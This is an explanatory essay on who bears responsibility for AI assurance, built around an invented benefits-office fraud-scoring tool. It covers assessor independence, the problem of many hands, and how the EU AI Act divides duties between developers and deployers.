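# Who Is Responsible for AI Assurance: Developers, Deployers, Regulators and Civil Society

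## What AI assurance is and who takes part in it

AI assurance is the work of checking whether an AI system is safe, lawful and fit for its job, and of showing the evidence to people who have to rely on the answer. The word comes from accountancy, where outside accountants examine a company's books so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results, and communicating the conclusion. Communication is necessary because a company that tests its software thoroughly but tells nobody gives others no reason to trust it.

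Assurance also needs a standard to check against. As the UK government puts it, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance". An assessor who reports that hiring software seems fair is giving an opinion, but other people can check a report that the software selects women and men at rates within a published limit. An assessment may cover an AI model (the trained component that turns inputs into outputs), the system around it that people use, or the organisation that runs the system.

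*Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) drew on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Most said that people in their regions seldom use the term "AI assurance". People there do much the same work under names such as "responsible AI" or "AI compliance".

### Regulation, safety engineering and audit

Regulation sets duties and penalties for breaching them, while assurance produces evidence about whether someone has met those duties or a voluntary standard. A law can also require assurance. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the law's requirements. British policy has relied more on the market. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, published by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), presents assurance as both a market-based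 way to manage AI risks and a complement to regulation.

Safety engineers change a system to make it safer, for example by adding a filter for harmful outputs, and assessors find out whether the filter works. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, notes that attacking a system to find its weaknesses does not fix them. Someone still has to retrain the model or build the safeguard. The same people often do both engineering and assessment, and some documents are used in both. One is the safety case, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

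The line between assurance and audit is less clear, because authors draw it in different places. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take their distinction from business accounting. In their account, an audit examines what a system produces, while assurance also examines how people designed, built and introduced it. Audits mostly come after release, whereas assurance continues throughout the system's life. They also see audits as more punitive, and assurance as working with staff to fix problems.

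Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for most of what Kim and colleagues call assurance. Their audits cover a company's governance and safety culture as well as its models, and continue as the systems change. They use "assurance" for the degree of confidence an audit provides, which they grade on four levels. The Australian Government's *Terms and definitions* describes an AI audit more simply as any internal or external evaluation of whether a system meets a set of requirements.

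Kim and colleagues' contrast between punishing and helping looks like the weakest part of their proposed scheme, and they say they chose the word "assurance" partly for its connotations. In the UK government's example of a bias audit, an outside auditor finds that a company's recruitment software favours applicants from a certain area, then helps the developers correct it. It seems simplest to treat audit as one method of assurance, a structured assessment against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. Kim and colleagues would accept at least that audit is part of assurance, since they call audits a major element of it.

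### Who counts as an assessor

Sources also differ on whether a company can assure its own product. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists developers (the organisations that build AI) and deployers (the organisations that use it in their own work) among those who carry out assurance. Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies, academics and advocacy groups, takes a similar view in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, which asks policymakers to recognise both internal and external work. Bogen uses the word more strictly, for efforts that generally involve some outside validation of a company's claims. A buyer who hears that a vendor has "assured" its product therefore can't tell from the word alone who checked it.

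The usual labels of first-, second- and third-party assessment are of some help. In first-party assessment, a company examines its own products or practices. Second-party assessors have a contract with the company, and third-party assessors are more independent, though Bogen notes that the boundary between the two is ambiguous. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which, read literally, could include another department of the same firm. A broader usage avoids some of these problems. Under it, an assessment is third-party whenever someone other than the developer or deployer carries it out, and who paid is reported separately.

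### The main methods

Most assurance work uses some mixture of these:

- In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out whom a system could affect and how, from privacy to equal treatment, ideally before the system goes into use.
- Testers run a system on prepared cases to measure its performance, and red teamers attack it to provoke harmful outputs or expose weak points.
- An auditor compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria and reports the finding.
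- Certification means that a certifying body confirms in writing that a product, a process or a person meets a published standard.
- Monitoring after release means measuring the system in use, since the software, the model inside it and the behaviour of its users can all change.

Bogen explains that "red teaming" covers two different jobs. Searching for unforeseen harms calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to explore, while testing existing safeguards may go better with specialists who know exactly what they are trying to elicit. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* reports that clients request monitoring less than any other assurance service. This low demand is a concern because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

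### An invented case: the benefits office

Suppose a city benefits office that pays housing support to residents buys a fraud-risk tool from a vendor to catch false claims. The vendor pays a larger company for access to that company's general-purpose language model and has written software around it. The model processes each application, along with bank statements and case notes, and the vendor's software converts the output into a score from 0 to 100. Managers at the office have decided that any claim scoring above 70 goes to an investigator and that payment stops until the investigator has finished.

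Two organisations in this story are developers, the model company and the vendor. (EU law calls the one that puts a system on the market the "provider".) Brundage and colleagues, who write about the most capable models, use "developer" more narrowly and would include the vendor only if it had significantly extended what the model can do. Developers know the technical detail best because they can see the training data and internal test results and talk to colleagues who will speak candidly. They can also change the product. A bad finding may cost them sales or delay a launch, although a fault they discover early costs them less than one that customers discover. Under this pressure, Bogen writes, in-house teams may pick the tests most likely to make the product look good, lawyers may resist putting results on paper, and companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations.

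The benefits office is the deployer. Its staff see the tool at work on real claims. They can change the threshold, retrain investigators or switch the tool off, but they cannot alter the model. If somebody shows that the tool flags honest people, the office faces repayments and public embarrassment, though it may also have a good case for a refund from the vendor. CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) describes the dispute that tends to follow, in which each side wants the other to be accountable. Developers may say that the buyer has to use the tool correctly, while the buyer's executives may say that its makers have to make it work.

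A hired assessor sees only what the client agrees to share, which might include training data, the model, or records of how the organisation manages the system. The UK government reports that firms withhold this material to protect commercial secrets, because they put delivery first, or because they don't appreciate the risks. Some also worry that sharing too much would weaken their security. Assessors can recommend changes but cannot make them. A bad finding may lose them the next contract, and Bogen thinks this could lead some to soften what they write. Assessors can at least report that they did not see enough. Kim and colleagues propose four overall grades, the lowest of which is for inadequate access.

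Regulators see what they can legally demand and what other people bring to them. They can write rules and, depending on their powers, fine an organisation or order it to stop. A bad finding gives a regulator evidence for enforcement, but it may also lead people to ask why the regulator had not noticed the problem sooner. The CDEI adds that one AI system can fall under several regulators, without it being clear which is ultimately responsible. The fraud tool, for example, could plausibly interest a data-protection authority, an equality body and whoever inspects welfare offices.

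Civil society means the charities, unions, journalists, academics and groups of affected people who work outside government and business. They choose their own questions and publish what they like. But they usually have to work from the public version of a product after its release, and Bogen notes that they may not realise when a developer has materially changed it. The benefits office's tool has no public version, so an advice charity in the city has only the letters its clients bring in. The charity can publicise a problem, complain to a regulator or help with appeals. Reporting a fault strengthens its case and standing if the finding is well founded, but damages its credibility if the finding is mistaken.

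Claimants have the most to lose from the tool and the least control over it. A claimant can appeal only if she knows there is something to appeal against. The CDEI says that people in her position need to understand enough about the use of AI in decisions affecting them to exercise their rights. If an assessment finds fault with the tool, her payments might be restored, but possibly after she has missed a rent payment. Assessors can overlook affected people even when they mean to include them. Kim and colleagues name affected communities as one of the six groups that an assessor should interview, but they spoke to nobody from those communities when they tried out their method on two real systems, one of them a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The 11 people they spoke to across the two systems included managers, developers and front-line staff.

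The facts about the fraud tool lie scattered among all these parties:

| Party | Facts it holds | Facts it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | What data went into the model, its known weaknesses, the date of each update | What happens to benefit claims that the model processes |
| Vendor | How the software turns the model's output into a score, error rates in its own tests | The model's training data, what investigators later found |
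| Benefits office | The threshold, which payments it stopped, what investigators found, who appealed | How the model and software arrived at a given score |
| Hired assessor | The vendor's test results and a sample of the office's files, under its contract | The model company's records, claims outside the sample |
| Regulator | Complaints, and any records it has demanded | That the tool exists, until somebody reports it |
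| Advice charity | That many of its clients with stopped payments have irregular wages | How many people the tool flags in total |
| Claimant | The real reason for an odd deposit in her bank account | That anyone has given her claim a score |

Suppose the charity suspects the tool of wrongly flagging people with irregular wages. To find out, someone would have to compare the vendor's scores with the office's investigation results, sort the claims by type of earnings, and ask claimants about cases the investigator may also have got wrong. If the trouble began in March, an update to the underlying model that month might explain it, and perhaps only the model company knows about the update. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited.

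Community assurance is testing, monitoring or documentation by affected people, volunteers or civil society without an official mandate. The charity does this when it collects its clients' letters and looks for a pattern. Official assurance is assurance that a public authority requires, licenses or carries out, such as when a regulator orders the benefits office to commission an audit of the tool.

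## Whether responsibility for assurance should be shared

No party in the benefits-office example knows enough to check the fraud tool alone, so several of them will have to contribute. That doesn't mean all of them should be responsible for the result. People who argue about this often define "responsible" differently, and some of their disagreement disappears once they say which definition they are using.

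### Four senses of responsibility

Being responsible for assurance can mean doing the checking, paying for it, answering for its quality, or being liable for harm that occurs despite it. Answering for a check means explaining it to someone entitled to ask, such as a regulator or a professional body, and taking the consequences if the work was poor. Being liable means owing compensation under the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability.

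Different parties can check a system, pay for the check, answer for its findings and compensate the people harmed. Suppose the vendor pays an audit firm to examine the fraud tool. An analyst runs the tests and a partner signs the report, so the partner has to answer for it if the tests missed the trouble with irregular wages. The claimants will probably seek their money from the benefits office, because it stopped the payments, even if nobody there ever saw the audit.

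After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government made BP manage the clean-up and compensate victims, although investigators and courts had not fully settled which companies and individuals had caused the spill. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) recounts this case in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. He calls people "responsible" if they contributed to an outcome and "accountable" if they have to answer for it or face sanctions. He wants the two groups to match as closely as possible, because penalties work poorly on people who can't reasonably see the failure as theirs.

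### Grounds for assigning the work

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a policy report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), finds good reasons to hold both developers and deployers to account. Developers have inside knowledge of a model and may be best placed to manage some of its risks, but its effects depend on where and how a deployer uses it. The NTIA wants developers to tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers to report back on what it did. It leaves the detailed division of duties for others to work out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) goes a little further by proposing to allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the duties of the regulated organisation that uses the AI.

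Principles like these can conflict when applied to a case. If the work should go to whoever knows most, the vendor and the benefits office would have to do it together, because the vendor holds the scores and the office holds the results of the investigations. If it should go to whoever has the most control, the office would be responsible in an emergency, since it can switch the tool off immediately, but the vendor or the model company would have to make any lasting repair.

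It also seems fair that whoever gains from a system should pay for checking it. The model company and the vendor both earn fees from the tool, and the office hopes to save money on false claims. Claimants gain little, if anything. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) similarly complain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that rules binding only the firms at the far end of the chain may shield the companies that built the technology and profit from each use of it.

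Lawyers who study accidents often ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If the vendor sells to 50 cities, one test by the vendor could save 50 offices from running their own, provided the offices send in their investigation results. If the threshold of 70 is at fault, the office could probably find the problem more cheaply by going through last year's claims. If a model update in March caused the trouble, the model company might have prevented it by sending an email about the update.

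None of these three is independent. A regulator or the advice charity has less to gain from a good result, and so does a hired assessor, though perhaps not much less if the vendor is paying. Unfortunately, independent parties often lack the relevant knowledge. Thompson observes that in offshore drilling, the people who know enough to regulate the industry tend to come from the same backgrounds as the people they regulate, and to see things the same way.

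The conflict eases if each ground settles a different kind of responsibility. A party's knowledge and low testing costs are reasons to have it do the testing, and its gain is a reason to have it pay. Control bears most on liability, because a party that could have stopped the harm has the weakest excuse for letting it happen. Independence matters for the reviewer. On this view, the vendor and the office would test the tool together, the vendor and the model company would cover much of the cost, and an outsider would review the results. That arrangement still involves at least four parties, which raises an old difficulty in political theory.

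### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejects the two usual responses, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" seldom suffers much for it, he argued in his later paper, and the gesture often cuts short the search for whoever made the mistakes. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, regardless of what they did. Thompson would instead ask whether each person's actions or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

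Many people involved with the fraud tool could plead ignorance. The engineer who released the March update had never heard of the benefits office. The vendor's programmer had never seen the office's caseload, and the manager who set the threshold relied on the vendor's advice. Thompson would not excuse all of them, because he argues that competent officials should anticipate common kinds of fault even if they can't foresee the particular mistake. By that standard, the programmer should have expected some claimants to have irregular wages.

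The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. According to Cobbe and colleagues, she argued that groups of people usually make software together, often using components that other groups made. She also observed that vendors claimed ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for what it did. Cobbe and colleagues think the problem has since grown, because many AI products depend on services that the supplier runs on its own machines and can change or withdraw. Their example is exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition.

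Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see its own supply chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing of the rest. This makes risk hard to assess, because an assessor needs to know both how a system was built and how it is used, and often no single party knows enough about both. Rules that ignore the horizon could make things worse. Cobbe and colleagues feared that a draft of the EU's AI Act would make some customers of AI services responsible for training and testing they had no part in, and that those customers might pretend they could vouch for that work.

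This argument draws on law and technology and does not estimate how many faults are missed. Researchers still lack much of the evidence needed for such an estimate. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes empirical documentation of the relationships between these organisations as relatively underdeveloped.

Widder and Nafus (2022) provide some direct evidence of how engineers see their own part. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, they interviewed 27 people with AI expertise, recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals. The interviewees, all but one of them men, included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, from small startups to firms with more than 100,000 workers.

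The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone else in the chain should deal with it. One engineer had built machine-translation demonstrations from existing components. He and his colleagues did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was part of an open-source project, and he believed "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another interviewee set aside no time for such questions because nobody above him had told him to worry about them. Some teams handed their ethics paperwork to contractors.

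A sample of 27 people, drawn partly from the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common this attitude is. Some interviewees also did more than their remarks about other people's jobs would suggest. One team removed parts of its tooling to make it harder for customers to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. One engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, whose workday ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

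### Whether a shared duty gets done

The interviews lend some support to one argument against sharing responsibility, that no one carries out a duty that everyone shares. Thompson writes that if everyone is responsible for a failure, "no one is likely to do anything about it". *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the ways AI escapes accountability, contains a similar warning about responsibility spread across roles, teams and levels of management.

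This could happen with the fraud tool. Checking costs money, and each party can assume that another has already done it. The vendor reads the model company's published test results and cuts back its own tests. The office sees the vendor's certificate and asks no questions, and the hired assessor assumes that the office would have noticed a flood of appeals. All four parties have a duty to check, but none has looked at irregular wages. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, several US agencies shared oversight of offshore drilling and none had overall authority, which Thompson thinks probably contributed to the disaster.

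One alternative to sharing responsibility is to assign it all to one party. The Center for Data Innovation, in a comment that NTIA quotes, argued that regulators should focus on the organisations that deploy algorithms, because those organisations make the most important decisions about how the algorithms affect society. Others favour strict liability, under which a firm owes compensation even if it was not at fault. The problem of many hands has already prompted such arguments, according to the legal scholarship site Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper.

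A single liable party would have a reason to press the others for information, but it might not get any. If the benefits office were solely liable, it still could not look inside the model, and Cobbe and colleagues report that large AI providers typically offer customers take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

A more promising answer is to divide the work into tasks and give each task one named owner. Thompson admits that his remedy for the problem of many hands creates more hands, but it defines their duties precisely, so that people know whom to blame if a task goes undone. The standard project management tool for this is the RACI matrix, a table that marks who is responsible for each task (does it), who is accountable (answers for it), who must be consulted and who must be informed. *HADA* (2025) includes one for an AI tool that decides on loans. Business managers own the strategy, data scientists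 hold the technical responsibility, and audit and ethics specialists step in when needed. Automated services issue the decisions and keep the logs, but a person still has to own the result, because nobody can fine a program or ask it to explain itself to a court.

### The matrix of Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues include a responsibility assignment matrix in their method for third-party assurance. It has six rows, for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. These are roles that people play, so a "deployer" here is someone who pilots a system and fits it into existing work, rather than a whole organisation. Five columns cover the life of the system:

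- deciding what it is for, and turning that into a technical problem
- collecting and processing data
- building the statistical model
- testing and validation
- deployment and monitoring

Each of the 30 cells should hold a role's level of responsibility at one stage. Kim and colleagues leave them all blank because the right entries may differ between systems. They expect some combinations, such as developers at the modelling stage, to matter for nearly every system, and they wrote more interview questions for those. Assessors can therefore use the matrix to decide whom to question about what, but someone else has to decide who should be responsible for each task.

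Kim and colleagues interviewed 11 people across their two trials, for one to two hours each. Four had worked on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had since abandoned it. The other seven were involved with a housing-assistance tool that was still in testing. Kim and colleagues learned that leaders at the private firm had pushed the project through to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A front-line worker on the housing project wanted concrete information about the tool's effects but had no way to get it.

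The roles were hard to separate. Three of the housing interviewees had each been a designer, a developer and a deployer. Since validation is part of the deployer's role, they may well have been checking their own work. Kim and colleagues also consulted six outside experts. Three of them suggested changes, such as adding a role for "integrators", for companies that use somebody else's model, as the fraud tool's vendor does.

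This evidence is thin, and Kim and colleagues call it exploratory. They didn't examine data, performance results or documentation from either system. They ran the trials themselves, and the experts judged the method after a ten-minute presentation. Part of the funding came through a university centre whose sponsor, PwC, sells assurance services. The trials also didn't compare projects with and without named owners, so they can't show whether naming an owner leads people to find or fix more faults.

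### Named owners for the fraud tool

Here is one way to divide up the inquiry into irregular wages, with a single owner for each task:

| Task | Owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Report changes to the model | Release manager at the model company | A list of the products that depend on it |
| Compare scores for people with steady and irregular wages | Lead analyst at the vendor | Investigation results from the office |
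| Record each stopped payment and how the case ended | Head of investigations at the office | Prompt notice of successful appeals |
| Review the comparison | Partner at the audit firm | Files from the vendor and the office |
| Decide whether the tool stays in use | Director of the office | The comparison and the review |
| Ask claimants about cases that investigators may have got wrong | Nobody yet | Claimants' trust, and money for interviewers |

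If the comparison never happens, people will at least know to ask the vendor's analyst why. But the office might refuse to send her its investigation results, perhaps on privacy grounds. Then she couldn't make the comparison, and naming her in the table would only lead people to blame her unfairly.

Somebody also needs the authority to fill in the table. A senior manager can do this within one company, but between companies it takes a contract or a law. It is better to do this early. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with safety-critical AI, offers a way to model roles so that organisations can build in responsibility during development.

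*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* considers the case of a risk that arises from the interaction of several firms' technologies and stays hidden until somebody uses them together. For example, the model might read bank statements correctly and the vendor's formula might work well for people on a salary, but together they might still flag every freelancer in the city. The analyst would catch this only by testing the whole tool on real claims, so the table should assign that testing to her.

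A neat table could also narrow people's attention. Widder and Nafus consider a remedy in which engineers stick to their own component and managers divide up the ethical work more clearly. They acknowledge that this would relieve engineers of having to think beyond their assigned tasks. Regulators, journalists and academics would then have to force attention to issues that people inside the supply chain could not raise.

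If the owners need overseers, those overseers may need overseeing too, and Thompson concedes that this could go on forever. His solution is to give overseers a different job from the people they oversee. For example, after the financial crisis that began in 2007, the US Senate voted for an independent board that would assign a rating agency to each new bond of a certain kind, to stop banks shopping around for a favourable rating. The board would have set standards for the agencies without rating any bonds itself. The final law left the proposal out, so it was never tested.

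Naming an owner for each task seems a good answer to the objection when people can foresee the task and the owner has the access and authority to do it. The parties should share the work, but each task should have only one owner. Liability can still be shared, since a court may split the cost of one harm among several firms.

### Whether civil society has a duty to check

No one is assigned the last task in the table. The advice charity looks like the obvious candidate because claimants already bring it their letters, but it is much less clear that the charity has a duty to do the work.

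The charity did not build, buy or profit from the tool, and it cannot alter it. By Thompson's criteria, it did nothing to cause the harm and has a good excuse for its ignorance, since other people hold the files. If its staff are volunteers, a duty to check would mean unpaid work on a product that earns other people money. Of the grounds for assigning the work, only knowledge and independence clearly support giving it to the charity, and the charity knows only about the people who come to it.

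Still, a charity that notices 30 similar letters and says nothing lets the harm continue when a phone call might stop it. Most people would probably think it ought to call. This is the ordinary duty to warn others when doing so takes little effort, and it is much less demanding than a duty to look for faults every month.

Kim and colleagues' method doesn't mark this difference clearly. Impacted communities and their advocates get a row in the matrix like everyone else, and the general interview questions ask participants what responsibility they had at each stage and how they fulfilled it. Those questions would be odd to ask a claimant who has just missed her rent. One front-line worker on the housing project doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. The RACI labels suit claimants better, because marking claimants as "consulted" or "informed" puts the duty on whoever has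 to consult or inform them.

Members of the public can still take on a duty if they agree to it on decent terms. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a national commission proposed including a citizens' advisory council in the oversight of drilling. Thompson describes an earlier federal panel's outline for such councils. Each would have 10 to 20 members, including directly affected people and residents who belong to no organised group. Government officials would attend without a vote, and governments would supply professional staff. It would be fair to ask council members to account for their work, because they would have accepted the job and have some means of doing it. Under Widder and Nafus' most radical proposal, everyone the software affects would also be paid for their part in creating it.

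Without such an agreement, civil society has a right to check AI systems but no general duty to do so. If the charity publishes its findings, it should get the facts right and protect its clients' privacy. The office would have to read the findings and reply, because otherwise the right would do little to help the people whose payments have stopped.

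## How duties are divided between developers and deployers

Assigning tasks between companies has little effect unless a contract or law enforces the assignment. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is probably the most detailed law that tries to assign such tasks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the Act's full definition of a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

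Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are safety-related parts of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, exam marking, border control and public benefits. If the benefits office were in an EU city, its fraud tool would very probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The annex's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to its entry on credit scoring.

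None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the purposes in Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities still have until 2 August 2030.

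A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although systems for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030. Selling one copy before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. The vendor could therefore sell the fraud tool to one city in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to others, and none of them would have to comply until August 2030.

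### What a provider must do

Before sale, a provider must make sure its system meets the Act's technical requirements, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 16 as amended, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires the provider to complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, add the CE mark manufacturers use to declare that products meet EU rules, and register the system in an EU database.

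The data requirement may matter most for claimants with irregular wages. A provider's test data has to be reasonably representative of the people the system is for, so a test set of salaried tenants would be inadequate for a city where many claimants are freelancers.

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system with written procedures for such areas as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. The provider must also state which managers and staff are responsible for each part. This resembles the table of named owners for the fraud tool, but covers only the vendor's own people. Under the Omnibus, providers can scale the system to their size, and small firms without partner or linked companies can follow a simplified version of some parts.

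After sale, the provider keeps its documentation and any logs it controls, and corrects faults. Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The European Commission must publish guidance on planning this work, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission was originally going to impose a binding template, but lawmakers removed that power to give providers more flexibility.

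Much of the data the vendor would need is in the benefits office's files. Article 26 requires deployers to pass on what they learn from monitoring only "where relevant", so the office could dispute what it has to share, and the vendor's analyst couldn't count on getting the investigation results she needs.

### Who checks the provider's work

In most cases, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Few of the systems in Annex III need a notified body, which is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved for this work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* gives the rule for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and SpringLex gives the rule for the annex's other seven areas. Much depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting its laws.

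| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including hiring, policing and public benefits | The provider |
| AI in products listed in Annex I | Whoever must assess the product under its own safety law |

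If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. A manufacturer that could already assess its own product may still do so if the standards it applies also cover the AI requirements.

The fraud tool is in one of the seven areas, so its CE mark would mean that the vendor had checked its own work and found it satisfactory. A manager at the benefits office could easily mistake the mark for independent approval.

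The Act limits outside assessment, at least at first, on the grounds that existing certifiers have experience with product safety and these systems pose different risks. An inexperienced certifier might catch little that the vendor had missed. But a vendor that assesses itself can pick tests that make its system look good, as Bogen warned. The vendor must prove conformity if an authority makes a reasoned request, which gives it some incentive to be honest.

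### What a deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties. The benefits office would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Because it is a public authority, it would also have to register its use of the tool and check that the vendor had registered the tool. It would have to tell claimants that it was using AI to help make decisions about them.

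The deployer has to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. If the provider tells an office to track the total number of flagged claims, the office could comply by doing only that and still miss a problem that affects only freelancers.

If the office has reason to think that normal use of the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the tool. Thirty similar letters from the advice charity might well count as such a reason, though the office would be the first to judge that.

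Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the office has to complete before first using the tool. According to Eduverse's copy, it must describe:

- how, how long and how often the office will use the tool
- which groups the tool is likely to affect, and what specific harm they risk
- who will oversee the tool
- what the office will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain

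The office sends the results to the authorities, using a questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office must design. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software is exempt.

An office could complete this assessment without testing anything. It has to name the groups at risk, but Article 27 does not require it to measure how often the tool is wrong about them or to speak to any of them. In similar cases, the office may also reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider. If the vendor gave all 50 of its cities the same assessment, the cities would save a lot of work, but one with an unusual number of freelancers might never notice that it differed from the others.

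The Omnibus now lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The office could use ethnicity data to check whether the errors about irregular wages fall mostly on one ethnic group. It would first have to establish that other data would not be enough, and it is not required to run the check.

### When a buyer becomes the provider

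Under Article 25, a deployer or any other company takes on all of a provider's duties if it does one of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is "substantial" if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Suppose the benefits office lowers its threshold from 70 to 50. If the vendor's assessment covered thresholds between 40 and 90, the office remains a deployer. If the vendor tested only at 70, the change is substantial if it makes the tool inaccurate enough to breach the requirements, which the office may have no way of knowing. Using the scores to decide who gets a council flat would more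 clearly be a substantial modification, because the vendor never assessed the tool for that purpose.

The rule on changed purposes could surprise people. An office that can't afford a fraud tool might paste claims into a general-purpose chatbot and ask which ones look suspicious. Under the Act, that could make the office the provider of a high-risk system, and it would then have to complete a conformity assessment and build a quality management system.

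The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The Omnibus states that this help includes handing over sufficient documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A company does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

That exception seems fair to a chatbot company that never meant its product to judge benefit claims. But one sentence in the terms of use could leave the office with a provider's duties and without the documents it needs to carry them out. Cobbe and colleagues had much the same fear about the draft Act. The office might try to rely on another paragraph of Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers and has no such exception. It is not obvious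 how the two paragraphs fit together. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to a list on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents.

### What model makers owe the companies that build on them

The vendor built its tool on another company's model. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required makers of general-purpose models to give customers like this vendor documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover what the model can and can't do, how to build it into other software, and what kinds of data went into it. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their makers must test them, including by attacking them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

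Little of the work a model company does under Article 55 would help the vendor. A company looking for large-scale risks has no particular reason to check how well its model reads a freelancer's bank statement, and it reports incidents to the authorities rather than to customers.

The written agreement under Article 25 is more promising. The vendor and the model company must specify in it the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs in order to comply. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April 2026 that negotiators had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final regulation requires the agreement to cover AI models, among other things, and adds fines.

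### The documents in the benefits-office example

Here are the main documents that these duties would produce for the fraud tool:

| Document | Writer | Reader | What the reader can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Model company | Vendor | How the model behaves in the vendor's own tests, but not what data went into it |
| Technical documentation | Vendor | Authorities, on request | Most of it, if they have the staff and the tool to hand |
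| Declaration and CE mark | Vendor | Benefits office | That they exist, and that the tool is in the EU database |
| Instructions for use | Vendor | Benefits office | Whether the stated accuracy matches the office's investigation results |
| Rights impact assessment | Benefits office | Authorities | Whether it is complete, but not whether the office named the right risks |
| Reports of risks and incidents | Benefits office | Vendor and authorities | The cases described, but not the ones the office missed |
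| Notice about the use of AI | Benefits office | Claimant | Very little |

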